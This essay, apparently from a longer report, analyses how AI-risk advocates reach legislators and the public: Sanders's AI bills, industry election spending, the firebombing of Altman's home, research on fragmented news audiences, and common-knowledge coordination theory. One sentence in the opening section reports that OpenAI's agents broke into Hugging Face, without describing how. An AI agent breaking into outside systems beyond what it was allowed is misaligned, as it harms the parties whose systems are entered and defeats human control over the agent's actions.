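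In late March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data center construction until Congress passed laws making AI safe, sharing its profits and holding down electricity prices. The bill did not define "safe". Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* noted that Sanders spoke about extinction at length, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for immigration raids, deepfakes and electricity costs. Moderate Democrats rejected the bill within hours, and one called it "idiocy". This looked very much like what Leicht had predicted.

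The next bill, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed on September 23, would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and impose prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Existential risk had been one concern among several, but now it gave the bill its name, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The coalition has so far not dropped that concern, although Republicans controlled Congress and the bill had little chance of passing.

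It is impossible to say how much of this came from the Berkeley meeting. In November 2025, Sanders had shared a stage with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI scientist who warns of extinction, and that December he had called for a halt to data center construction. Between the two bills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave him a much better argument than any briefing could. Leicht thinks Sanders's wing of the party would have turned against AI companies anyway, and calls the safety advocates' contribution "real if hard-to-size". The advocates' most likely effect was on what Sanders said about AI, since he now talks about losing control of it as well as about billionaires and jobs.

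### Voters, insiders and money

Alex McCoy, who ran the left wing of Humans First, calls Leicht's position a kind of "anti-politics". In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argues that Congress will deal with AI, and that the organized constituencies that take part will shape the law. A persuasive argument alone will never outweigh the industry's money, he says, so people who fear extinction need allies with votes. Those allies will come to a protest about jobs, surveillance or children, and McCoy thinks these concerns all stem from a few unaccountable billionaires gathering too much power.

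Barberá and colleagues found that legislators follow their own supporters, which fits McCoy's view. But his prescription may be harder to carry out than he suggests, because people who agree with him may still not act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, an experimental study in several countries, tested competing political messages about AI's economic effects. The messages changed people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less willing to take political action.

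Critics also say that the inside route has made AI safety look like a private club. Researchers, donors and company staff in the field often know one another socially, and some move between these roles. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. In a 2024 survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, the main complaints about their field were that it was too theoretical and too insular. Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he sees a risk that many people in the field are "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would hurt those companies.

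The charge matters most to people who want to work through elites, because they rely mainly on their credibility. An official who learns that the independent expert, the think tank and the charity share a donor may discount all three. The shared funding predates any movement, although Leicht treats this danger as one that a movement would create.

The AI companies also have better access. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Sanders privately for an hour in June 2026 to discuss public ownership of AI. If Altman can get an hour with one of his fiercest critics in the Senate, he can presumably meet other senators too. A nonprofit that briefs a legislator once has to assume that company lobbyists will be back the following week.

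Leading the Future, the AI industry's main political fund, claimed in spring 2026 to have raised $140 million. CNBC counted 28 candidates the fund had backed, of whom 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. The fund also opposed Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-sponsored his state's AI safety law and lost a congressional primary in June. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put AI-related spending for and against him at more than $15 million.

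The 25 wins are weaker evidence than they seem, because a fund that wants a good record can back likely winners, and most of the candidates backed by the rival fund, Public First Action, also won. Bores's defeat probably affected other legislators more, because they can worry about being next without proof that the money beat him. A briefing can convince a legislator that a danger is real but can't protect her if she acts on it, whereas McCoy's organized voters might.

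### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had reportedly written online about extinction from AI and posted 34 messages over about two years on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. A blog in his name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

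Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the industry figures who blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers". The argument is worth considering even for people who distrust him. If a listener believes that a handful of executives are about to kill everyone, violence against one of them can look like self-defense. If one listener in ten million would act on that belief, a message to a hundred million people will reach about ten such listeners, while a briefing for senators will almost certainly reach none. Some campaigners have also been careless. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted with its new head of public engagement, John Sherman, after about two weeks, when clips surfaced of him saying that a proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words.

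PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence. Transformer's article on "normies" argued that political organizing makes violence less likely because it gives angry people something else to do. Climate campaigners have told the public for decades that civilization is at stake without setting off a wave of attacks on oil executives. Much of the online applause for the attack came from people outside the AI safety movement, who seemed to see Altman mainly as a rich man imposing his technology on everyone else. *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) predicts that such incidents will get worse as people with many other grievances take up the subject of AI.

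One attack cannot show whether alarming messages raise or lower the rate of violence, and both sides have reasons to prefer their own answer. The man's alleged reading, which included a book, blogs and a chat server, doesn't clearly support either side. None of these was a national broadcast, and they would all still have been available if campaigners had spoken only to senators. A warning about extinction is alarming however calmly someone gives it, but campaigners can control whether they present named people as the enemy and whether they offer listeners something lawful to do.

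### Briefings that become clips

In practice the two routes often overlap. A clip of Soares discussing his book at a Harvard science event went viral on TikTok, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). The institute also promoted a short clip of him at a CNBC summit for chief executives. In each case he addressed a small, influential audience, and the recording reached a much larger one at almost no extra cost.

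Influence also travels from the public to decision-makers. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a congressional hearing, and he cited it a month later when he announced a bill on controlling AI. Its publisher sold the book to the general public, so he could have picked it up anywhere. Viewers who use ControlAI's email tool write to some of the same legislators its staff want to brief. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that, after the midterms, Sanders quoted AI scientists and executives in a Senate speech, then cited polls and local votes against data centers as the reason Congress had to listen.

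Even a private meeting can become public within minutes. On September 16, Sanders held a closed briefing for senators of both parties with Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported the plan a week earlier, and Sanders spoke to journalists outside as soon as the briefing ended. That publicity helps a campaign that wants attention, but it makes Leicht's quiet compromises harder, because a senator who might have conceded a point in private now has to explain to her supporters why she attended.

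## How much today's audiences still overlap

Viewing shares don't show whether small audiences consist of different people, which anyone trying to warn the public needs to know. A Fox News viewer who also watches NBC can still see a warning that Fox doesn't air, but if she watches only Fox, its producers decide whether she sees the warning on television at all.

### Counting shared users

Audience duplication, the share of a population that uses both of two outlets, is higher when measured over a month than over a day, because people have more chances to use both.

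Two popular outlets will share many users even if people choose at random, so researchers compare the observed overlap with the overlap expected by chance. Suppose 20 percent of people use outlet A and 10 percent use outlet B. If using one had nothing to do with using the other, 20 percent of B's users would also use A, or 2 percent of the population. If 6 percent of survey respondents use both, the overlap is three times what would be expected by chance.

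That 6 percent of the population makes up 60 percent of B's users but only 30 percent of A's. A story that runs only on A can therefore reach most of B's audience, while a story that runs only on B misses 70 percent of A's. If both outlets run it, it reaches 24 percent of the population, compared with 28 percent if the overlap were at chance level. The overlap reduces the total reach of a campaign that can get onto both outlets, but it lets one that can get onto only A reach more of B's users.

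Two outlets can share more users than chance would predict without appealing to the same tastes, because some people follow the news and others don't. Suppose half the population never follows the news, and in the other half 40 percent use outlet A and 20 percent use outlet B. Even if those people choose each outlet at random, 8 percent of them will use both. That is 4 percent of the whole population, double the 2 percent expected by chance when A reaches 20 percent of the population and B reaches 10 percent.

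In 2012, James Webster and Thomas Ksiazek used Nielsen data to compare the audiences of 236 American television channels and websites. The audiences overlapped heavily, which suggested that people spread their attention over many of the same outlets instead of forming separate, loyal groups. *Are News Audiences Increasingly Fragmented?*, a study of print, television and online news in six countries, also found a surprising amount of overlap. Audiences were more fragmented in Denmark and Britain than in Spain and the United States, and online audiences were no more fragmented than offline ones.

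Even Fox News and CNN share more viewers and website visitors than chance predicts, according to *Pathways to Fragmentation* (2018). This overlap doesn't show how people came to use both. Some may deliberately check the other side's coverage, while others may follow links from a search engine or social network. A change to the search engine's software could quickly end the overlap that comes from search links. Overlap also measures only shared use of outlets, not contact between people, as *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) points out.

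### Brief visits and long ones

A more serious objection is that duplication counts a glance the same as an hour of viewing. For example, two towns might each have two news channels and 100 people who watch ten hours of news a month. In the first town, everyone spends six minutes on one channel and the rest of the time on their favorite. In the second, 40 people divide their time equally between the channels and 60 watch only one.

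| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| People who use both channels | 100% | 40% |
| Viewing time spent away from the favorite channel | 1% | 20% |

The first town is much better mixed when measured by duplication, but its people are almost completely separate when measured by viewing time, and the second town is the mixed one. Webster and Ksiazek's finding could therefore hold in a country where most people hear nearly all their news from one side.

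The more useful measure depends on the message. Six minutes of viewing is enough to learn that a war has started, because every channel will repeat it. Someone who watches for only six minutes will almost certainly miss an interview about AI risk that airs once.

By repeating a subject, a program can reach many people who each watch only briefly. Kim and Carlson (2026), in *Assessing Fox News Exposure Across Platforms*, report that *Tucker Carlson Tonight* had an average audience of about 1.63 million in April 2022, but that 21.5 million different people saw some of it during the month. A single guest appearance would have reached roughly 1.63 million people. A subject the host returned to every night could have reached many more, though most of them would have heard only part of the argument.

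### Partisan viewers

Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, measured overlap by the time people spent on news. They used Nielsen panels that recorded the television viewing of about 85,000 Americans and the desktop browsing of about 60,000 in an average month from 2016 to 2019. They called a person's news diet partisan in a given month if at least half of their news time went to sources on one political side. About 17 percent of Americans had such a diet on television, split almost evenly between left and right, and about 4 percent had one online. This evidence suggests that cable is a greater cause for concern about echo chambers than the internet, which people usually blame.

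The 17 percent figure depends on counting CNN as a left-wing channel and on setting the threshold at half. The combined left and right figures from Muise and colleagues vary widely across definitions.

| Channels counted as partisan | At least half of news time | At least three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, MSNBC and CNN | 17.1% | 12.4% |
| Fox News and MSNBC only | 12.0% | 8.6% |

The strictest television figure is about half the headline number, but the strictest online figure is only about 1 percent. By the looser definition, 26 percent of people aged 55 and over had a partisan television diet, compared with 7 percent of those under 25. The online estimate is less reliable than the television one because it leaves out phones. Muise and colleagues cite evidence that people's news habits are similar on phones and desktops, but their data end in 2019, before short-video feeds became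 a common source of news.

Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective Exposure and Echo Chambers in Partisan Television Consumption*, measured viewing in hours rather than shares. They linked viewing records from Nielsen, cable boxes and smart televisions to voter registrations, and estimated that about one in seven Americans watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month. *Love Fox?* (Lempinen, 2023) reports that among registered Republicans who watch that much Fox News, only 13 percent also watch at least an hour a month of national broadcast news. Among Democrats who watch that much CNN and MSNBC, the figure is 36 percent. In both parties, fewer than one in ten heavy viewers watch the other side's channels for four hours a month.

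More than half of the people who watch partisan channels are weak partisans, independents or people who identify with the other party, according to Dolan (2025), *Partisan TV consumption more widespread and isolated than previously thought*, a summary of the same study. Many of them may be open to a warning even if their channel's politics suggest otherwise.

About one in four Republican primary voters watches more than eight hours of Fox a month, according to Broockman and Kalla. Barberá and colleagues found that legislators respond more to their own party's supporters than to the general public, so a campaign that needs Republican votes in Congress can hardly skip Fox.

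The studies seem to disagree about which audience is larger. Dolan reports that heavy viewers of partisan television outnumber viewers of national broadcast news. Hosseinmardi and colleagues find that about 50 percent more Americans get most of their television news from the broadcast networks than from cable. The results probably differ because Dolan's eight-hour threshold favors channels that show news all day. Reaching it takes 16 half-hour newscasts, so someone whose only news is NBC's evening newscast twice a week falls well short. Hosseinmardi and colleagues include her because they require only 30 minutes a month and classify people by where they spend most of their news time.

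Studies also seem to disagree about how long people keep these habits. Muise and colleagues found that only about one in four partisan television diets, and one in twenty online, lasted six months. They concluded that long-lasting echo chambers on television hold about 4 percent of the population. Broockman and Kalla, however, found that viewers' habits were very stable. By Muise's count, a person who usually gives Fox 55 percent of her news time leaves the partisan group if she gives it 45 percent one month, even though she has barely changed what she watches. The 4 percent figure therefore probably underestimates how many people rely on one side's channels year after year.

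### Whether the channels carry the same stories

Separate audiences would do little harm if every channel covered the same things, as the three networks did in 1970. To find out whether they still do, Hosseinmardi and colleagues collected transcripts of national news programs on ABC, CBS, NBC, CNN, Fox News and MSNBC from December 2012 to October 2022. They split the transcripts into 13.4 million segments of up to 150 words and used software to label those on any of 24 topics. For each pair of channels, they averaged the differences in airtime across the topics.

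The gaps among the three broadcast networks were small and did not grow. Cable channels already differed from broadcast in 2012 and moved further away over the decade. CNN and MSNBC became more alike, and both moved away from Fox. During the Biden presidency, Fox gave immigration about three times as much airtime as the next-highest channel.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also estimated how often a listener could identify a channel from one or two words on a given topic. The broadcast networks were hard to tell apart, while the cable channels became easier to recognize. Most of that change came from cable's straight news programs, although its opinion shows contained the most extreme language.

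The 24 topics in the comparison account for 55 percent of cable segments but only 28 percent of broadcast segments, so the comparison would miss any differences between the networks in the other 72 percent. Within the 24 topics, the broadcast networks gave more time than cable to technology, disasters and drugs, while cable gave more time to subjects that helped one party. A warning about a technology therefore fits more naturally on broadcast, at least until the parties start fighting over it.

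Very large events can make channels' coverage more alike. In *How Media Storms and Topic Diversity Influence Agenda Fragmentation*, Gruszczynski (2020) measured how closely different groups of American news channels matched in the time they gave each subject, using seven-day windows from 2007 to 2012. They matched more closely when one or a few big stories dominated the news. The effect was clear for broadcast but absent for cable, although an earlier study he cites found that liberal and conservative cable channels both turned heavily to the economy during the crash of 2008. All six channels in the Hosseinmardi study also raised and lowered their coverage of vaccination together. A story about a crash or a vaccine can therefore reach people who share no outlets, though they may hear very different accounts of it.

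Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, tested what happens when viewers switch to a network they rarely watch. In late 2020 they recruited roughly 800 registered voters who regularly watched Fox News and rarely watched CNN. These voters reported watching about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92 percent called themselves Republicans, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). The researchers offered more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week instead of Fox, and paid them to take quizzes that checked whether they were paying attention.

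*Can changing your media diet change your attitudes?* (News Literacy Matters, 2022) reports that after a month, the CNN group had less polarized attitudes about current events and more moderate views of politicians and parties. Broockman and Kalla attribute part of the change to "partisan coverage filtering", which Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, explains as a network's habit of choosing what to report based on whether it helps its side.

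The result suggests that even committed viewers will take in news their own channel leaves out, which is encouraging for anyone with an unfamiliar message. But paying them to watch cost up to about $450 a person, not counting other expenses, and people who accept such an offer may be more open-minded than those who refuse. No campaign could move Fox's audience to another channel this way, so a warning meant for them would have to appear on Fox itself.

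### Whether Americans worry about the same things

People who hear about different issues should come to worry about different ones. For decades, pollsters have asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Edy and Meirick (2019), in *A Nation Fragmented*, studied the answers from 1975 to 2014 and found less agreement than in the heyday of broadcast news.

Camargo, John and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Volatility of the Political agenda in Public Opinion*, propose a useful way to put a number on such agreement, which they apply to polls and news in Britain and Germany. They calculate an effective number of issues:

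Effective number of issues = 2^H, where H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of attention each issue receives. If people divide evenly among four problems, the effective number is 4. If 70 percent name one problem and the rest divide evenly among the other three, it falls to about 2.6.

Camargo and colleagues note that Edy and Meirick found little change in how fast issues came and went, even as public concern spread over more of them. This suggests that a warning now competes with more issues for the public's concern, but may hold that concern for as long as before.

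The media cannot be the only reason Americans' concerns have grown more diverse. Camargo and colleagues also cite earlier research that found this trend from the 1950s to the 1990s, so it began while three networks still held most of the audience. Edy and Meirick consider two possible causes in the later period, that people pay less attention to news and that outlets differ more in what they cover. They also find that public concern can still converge when news outlets are highly consistent about what matters.

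In surveys from October 2023 to May 2025, Americans shared a concern about the economy but were divided over policy and politics, according to the Weidenbaum Center's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*.

When people's concerns are spread across many issues, it may be harder for them to ask for government action. In *Beyond polarization and priming*, Meirick and Edy (2022) found that a more diverse public agenda was associated with less trust in government over the same four decades. Distrust may scatter people's concerns, or something else may drive both.

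### What outsiders can see of a feed

The companies that run algorithmic feeds can count how many users saw both of two clips, but outside researchers usually see only each clip's total views, which don't measure overlap. Ten creators who each reach 3 percent of the country would together reach 30 percent if no one watches more than one of them, about 26 percent if their audiences overlap only by chance, and 3 percent if they all reach the same people. The public view counts could be identical in all three cases. If the ten creators cover AI risk and appear on one another's channels, they probably share more viewers than they would by chance and so reach less than 26 percent together.

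Kim and Carlson show how uncertain the number of people engaging with news online can be, even for one of the most studied outlets in America. In April 2022, Fox News posts on Facebook received 16.8 million likes, comments and other interactions. If each came from a different American, about 5 percent of the population took part. But the total would be the same if about 8,700 people had each responded once to every post. The count also includes users in other countries and leaves out everyone who read a post without reacting. Kim and Carlson got these numbers from CrowdTangle, a research tool that Facebook's owner, Meta, closed in August 2024.

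In a survey of 1,564 Americans, about 22 percent said they got news from Fox in some form, and 43 percent of those used more than one platform. Those who watched on television were 56 on average and those who used X were 39, although the X group had only 16 respondents.

Even people who follow the same outlet may see different stories from it. Kim and Carlson matched Fox's posts to its broadcasts and found that morning shows' share of the posts on X was 1.5 times their share of airtime, while evening opinion shows' share of the posts on YouTube was 1.25 times their share of airtime. An interview on a daytime Fox program might therefore never reach the channel's YouTube audience. Kim and Carlson also cite a 2025 study by Di Martino and colleagues, which found that people sort politically both by which platforms they choose and by what they follow on each one.

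On Facebook, users' own choices limited their exposure to opposing political content more than ranking software did. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* describes this comparison, which also included the effects of friendship networks. Ranking reduced exposure by about 8 percent for liberals and 5 percent for conservatives. The evidence comes from a feed built mainly around posts by friends and followed accounts, so it may not apply to TikTok, where software fills most of the feed with videos from people the user has never followed. To measure overlap there, researchers would need to know what the same group of people saw over the same days, ideally on several platforms.

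### Who hears a story and who misses it

A shared story most easily reaches people who watch broadcast news. The three networks cover much the same topics, so a story they all carry reaches these viewers whichever network they prefer. But the share of adults who rely mainly on broadcast for news fell from 35 percent in 2016 to 25 percent in 2023, according to Moser (2025), a University of Pennsylvania account of the Hosseinmardi study. People who read news online are also fairly easy to reach, since even the most partisan readers in the Muise study got some of their news from centrist sites.

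Heavy news viewers are likely to hear a widely covered story many times. In the Muise study, people who watched mostly left- or right-leaning cable news made up 21 percent of Americans but accounted for 64 percent of all television news viewing. A campaign that adds up the audiences for its appearances on these channels may be counting many of the same people repeatedly.

Viewers of Spanish-language news are even more separate. Muise and colleagues found that almost none of them watched other television news. Univision and Telemundo, the main Spanish-language networks, have about 5 percent of the television news audience, according to Hosseinmardi and colleagues. Most of these viewers won't see a story on television if only English-language channels cover it, although some may see it online.

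The largest group outside the shared audience is people who watch almost no news. Among Americans with traditional television service, the share watching less than 30 minutes of television news a month rose from 27 percent in 2016 to 53 percent by the end of the study. Meanwhile, cable's news audience grew only slightly, so far more broadcast viewers stopped watching news than switched to partisan channels. The study's panel leaves out people who have given up cable and satellite for streaming, and some of the 53 percent certainly read news on their phones. But Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite evidence that Americans spend about five times as long on television news as on online news, and that online news has not grown enough to make up the difference.

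People who avoid news altogether are harder to reach than Fox's or Univision's viewers, even though those audiences are more isolated. A campaign can ask for an interview on Fox or prepare one in Spanish, but it has no equivalent program to book for people who avoid news. A warning is more likely to reach them through a drama, a creator they watch for other reasons, or someone they know.

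## What a shared broadcast does that separate viewings do not

Ten creators with separate audiences may reach 30 percent of the country with a warning about AI, but each viewer doesn't know how many other people have heard it. If that makes no difference, a campaign should buy whatever viewing time is cheapest. If it does, the campaign may do better to pay more to reach people who watch together, or to find another way to let viewers know that others have heard the warning too.

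### Sixty people who each think they are alone

In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2003) explains the advantage of a shared audience with a story about two co-workers separated on a crowded bus. A friend on the sidewalk shouts to them both to come for a drink. Each will get off only if the other does. If both hear the shout but can't see each other, both may stay on. Even if one sees the other look up, she may stay on, because he may not know that she heard. If their eyes meet, they both get off, because the shout is then common knowledge, meaning that each knows about it, knows that the other knows, and so on.

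Chwe, a political scientist, calls this a coordination problem, in which each person wants to act only if enough others do. He distinguishes it from free riding, in which people would rather leave the work to others no matter how many take part. Common knowledge helps with coordination but does little about free riding.

Suppose that nobody in a group of 100 people will say publicly that AI could cause human extinction unless she expects at least 40 others to say so too. A campaign convinces 60 of them with a video that each watches alone. If each guesses that about ten others agree with her, nobody speaks, and the silence seems to confirm the guess. If the campaign instead shows the video to all 60 in one hall and asks for a show of hands, each can count 59 others who agree, and all 60 can speak. They still might not, because anyone who expects the rest to stay silent has reason to stay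 silent too.

Privately telling people how many others agree with them may not be enough to get them to speak up. If a pollster sends each of the 60 a separate letter with the correct total, each learns that 59 others agree with her. But she doesn't know that they got the same letter, so she may assume that they still feel alone and will say nothing.

The size of each audience also matters. If the 60 watch in three halls of 20, each person can count only 19 others, and nobody speaks. If 45 watch in one hall and 15 in another, the 45 can speak, and the other 15 can join in after hearing them. A warning therefore needs one group large enough to start, but it may not need the whole country's attention at once.

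People differ in how large a crowd they need before they will join a protest. Chwe describes militants who will turn up almost alone, moderates who wait for a respectable crowd, and hangers-on who like crowds. Without any broadcast, a few militants can set off a chain in which each person who speaks out brings in someone slightly more cautious. But the chain stops if the next person needs a larger crowd than has already formed, and nobody can see in advance where that will happen. Pinker (2025), in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, uses common knowledge to explain revolutions that seem to come without warning.

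People seem to behave roughly as the theory predicts. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas and colleagues, 2014) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a larger one that they would get only if the partner made the same choice. More of them took the risk when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both than when a messenger told them both or when each heard privately.

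How much a shared broadcast matters to a campaign depends on what the campaign asks people to do. Separate viewings may work just as well for getting people to vote or to email a legislator through ControlAI's tool, because someone can do either without caring whether anyone else does. Raising extinction at a staff meeting or sponsoring a bill to ban superintelligence depends more on how others will respond.

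### Beer, batteries and the Super Bowl

Chwe used advertisers' spending as evidence of what a shared audience is worth. Some products are more attractive when other people buy them too. When Apple introduced the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl, the computer could exchange data easily only with other Macintoshes. Viewers learned about the machine from the commercial, and also knew that a large part of the country had just heard about it.

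Chwe counted Super Bowl commercials from 1989 to 2000 and found 86 for beer, 71 for soft drinks, 70 for cars and 39 for movies, but only two each for batteries, motor oil and breakfast cereal. This fits the theory that shared broadcasts suit products people use or discuss together, since people drink beer with friends and talk about movies but rarely care which batteries their neighbors use. The counts also fit a simpler explanation, that football fans drink a lot of beer.

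For a better test, Chwe examined 119 brands that advertised on ABC, CBS and NBC in three months of 1988 and 1989. He classed 18 of them as "social", meaning that a person is more likely to buy the product if others do. Social brands advertised on programs with an average audience of 7.1 million households, compared with 5.6 million for the other brands. They also paid more per thousand households, $10.20 compared with $5.40. Most of that gap came from the kinds of viewers they reached, but after Chwe adjusted for age, sex, income and other differences, social brands still paid $1.17 more per thousand, or about 20 percent.

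Thirteen of the 18 social brands were beers, and Chwe acknowledges that his result may reflect something about beer drinkers. Even if he is right, a 20 percent premium would barely narrow the gap in cost per minute between a Super Bowl advertisement and the *AI 2027* video. But the advertisers were choosing between more and less popular network programs, all with millions of people watching at once, so their choices are weak evidence of how much a shared broadcast is worth compared with a video that people watch alone. Buying an unfamiliar beer is also much less risky than taking an unpopular position in public.

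Prices have since moved as Chwe's theory would suggest. The University of Chicago's business school reports that the cost of a 30-second Super Bowl spot roughly doubled over about ten years, while the audience it could reach fell 9 percent. Each of the 30 most popular influencers on Instagram had more followers than the game had viewers, yet advertisers paid more for a spot during the game. They may have been paying for common knowledge, or for one of the last ways to reach so many people in one evening.

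### A soap opera from the town hall

Eric Arias, a political scientist, ran the most direct test of whether people respond differently to a program when they know others have heard it. In 2013, working with UNESCO, he went to San Bartolomé Quialana, a village of about 2,500 people in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. A local organization had helped produce a 57-minute audio soap opera about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. The village played it over a loudspeaker on top of the town hall, but hills kept the sound from reaching some homes clearly.

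Arias used the hills to create four groups. Outside the loudspeaker's range, he chose some households at random to receive the program on a CD, and his staff hinted to these households that they might be the only ones getting it. The other households there did not receive the program. Within range, he invited some households at random to listen together in a cafeteria beside the town hall, while the rest could hear the loudspeaker from home. Over the next few days, interviewers questioned 340 people in 200 households.

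Listening to the CD alone had no detectable effect. The people invited to the cafeteria scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than the CD group on an index of all six outcomes, which would move a typical member of the CD group to about the 67th percentile. They were 20 percentage points more likely to say they would step in or call the police if a neighbor beat his wife, 20 points more likely to sign a petition for a support group, and 16 points more likely to say they would teach their children to share housework equally.

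The largest gap, about 0.65 standard deviations, was in whether people thought their neighbors saw the violence as a serious problem. The CD listeners also heard the script's line that the citizens of Quialana believe beating women is wrong, but being told this apparently had little effect on people who didn't know their neighbors were listening. Beliefs about the village also shifted among people who could hear the loudspeaker but hadn't been invited, though the evidence that they were more willing to act was weaker.

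Chwe cites the study as support for his theory in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, an article that Farrell (2015) posted. The study is good evidence, but it comes from one village and one hour of audio. Who could hear the loudspeaker depended on the hills rather than random assignment, so the two parts of the village may have differed in ways that Arias's checks missed. Only about one in four of the invited households sent anyone to the cafeteria. Those who went could also talk afterward, so discussion may explain part of the effect.

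The invited villagers also became more pessimistic about whether the next generation of men would be less violent. Arias suggests that the broadcast may have made clear how common the violence was, or made people expect a backlash. Arias also notes that the soap opera suggested no way for listeners to act. A campaign that gets a country talking about extinction could convince people that everyone is worried and nobody can do anything, especially if it offers them nothing to do.

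Shared media can also strengthen the view a campaign opposes. In a randomized experiment in Burkina Faso, women who received radios in areas with ordinary programming became 5.2 percentage points less likely to use contraception (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, *The media or the message*, 2022). The drop was concentrated among women who wanted fewer children. Glennerster and colleagues think the radio increased the pressure on these women to follow the majority, who used no contraception.

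In areas where stations ran an intensive family planning campaign, having a radio raised contraceptive use by about the same amount, mainly because women learned more about contraception. Their preferences and views about gender hardly changed. This is a point in favor of separate viewings, since a person can learn a fact alone. People who have never heard of the extinction risk first need to learn about it, and they can do that from a video on a phone.

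### Three small outlets in one week

A campaign that can't get a national broadcast may be able to persuade several small outlets to cover one subject at the same time. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) tested this over 18 months. The researchers spent nearly five years winning the cooperation of 48 mostly small American news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments.

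For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write about one subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration, jobs or climate. The outlets chose the subject and wrote the articles as they normally would. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose which week the articles would run. They did this 35 times and compared what Americans posted on Twitter in the two weeks.

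On the first day, posts about the whole policy area rose by 19.4 percent. Over the week, the articles led to an average of 13,166 extra posts, or 62.7 percent of a normal day's volume and about 10 percent of a normal week's. The number of different people posting rose by 23.9 percent on the first day, so the increase did not come only from the same people posting more often. The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points toward the articles' position, though King and colleagues can't say whether anyone changed their mind.

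That is a large effect for an average of three articles in small publications, but there was little discussion of these subjects to begin with. A new episode of the television drama *Scandal* set off about a hundred times as much activity on Twitter. The researchers also looked informally at *New York Times* stories that appeared when little else was happening. After one on fracking and drinking water, discussion of water quality rose by more than 300 percent in a day.

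Effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and people in different regions. King and colleagues conclude that "the national conversation really is one conversation", at least among people who use social media. That is encouraging for anyone worried about fragmentation, although 35 experiments could easily be too few to detect moderate differences between groups. The data also come from 2014 to 2016, when software determined less of what people saw online.

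The best reason for small outlets to coordinate is that the effect had faded to about zero by the sixth day. If three outlets published a week apart, the first article's effect would be gone before the second appeared. Suppose each article would prompt 15 people to speak, and another person would join only if she saw 40 others speaking. With the articles a week apart, she would see only 15 at a time and would never join. If all three ran on the same day, she would see 45 and could join them.

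King and colleagues compared weeks with coordinated articles to weeks with none of the planned articles, so their experiment can't show whether three articles together produce more total discussion than three published separately. The argument for coordination is that the effect fades quickly and that people have thresholds. On that reasoning, a campaign with 20 willing creators would do better to have them all cover one incident in the same week than to let each choose a date.

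### Hearing it from several people

Damon Centola, a sociologist who studies how behavior spreads, has a different objection to separate viewings that also applies to broadcasts. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, distinguish between simple and complex contagions. A soccer score spreads as a simple contagion because a person can learn it from any one source and pass it on at once. In a complex contagion, people need to hear from at least two different sources before they act, and hearing from the same person twice doesn't count.

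Centola and Macy think costly, risky or controversial ideas spread by complex contagion, meaning that people need to encounter them from several others before adopting them. A strange claim seems less likely to be one person's invention if several people make it. Joining a movement feels more acceptable if friends already belong, and joining may achieve little until enough others have done so. Emotions also build when people gather. A warning that AI could kill everyone is a good candidate for a complex contagion because many people find it bizarre and speaking up about it can be embarrassing.

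Most people's acquaintances are scattered across different groups, which makes them useful for spreading job openings and gossip. Close friends tend to know one another and hear the same news, and a complex contagion needs that repetition. To pass from one community to another, it needs what Centola and Macy call a wide bridge, which is several ties between the same two groups. For this kind of spread, "we need more than awareness", Centola told Undark's *Spread of Behavior*.

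Chwe reaches a similar conclusion through common knowledge. In one example, four people will each act only if at least three of them do. If their friendships form a square, each person talks to two neighbors and learns that both are willing to act on the same terms. But she doesn't know whether the fourth person is willing, so she can't tell whether either neighbor has found enough support, and nobody acts. If the same number of friendships instead connects three people to one another and the fourth to only one of them, each of the three knows that the other two have the same information, so those three act.

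Supporting evidence comes from the 1964 Freedom Summer, when volunteers went to Mississippi to register black voters. The sociologist Doug McAdam found that people with a close tie to another potential volunteer were more likely to take part, while having an acquaintance among them made no difference. This correlation could arise because close friends are often alike to begin with.

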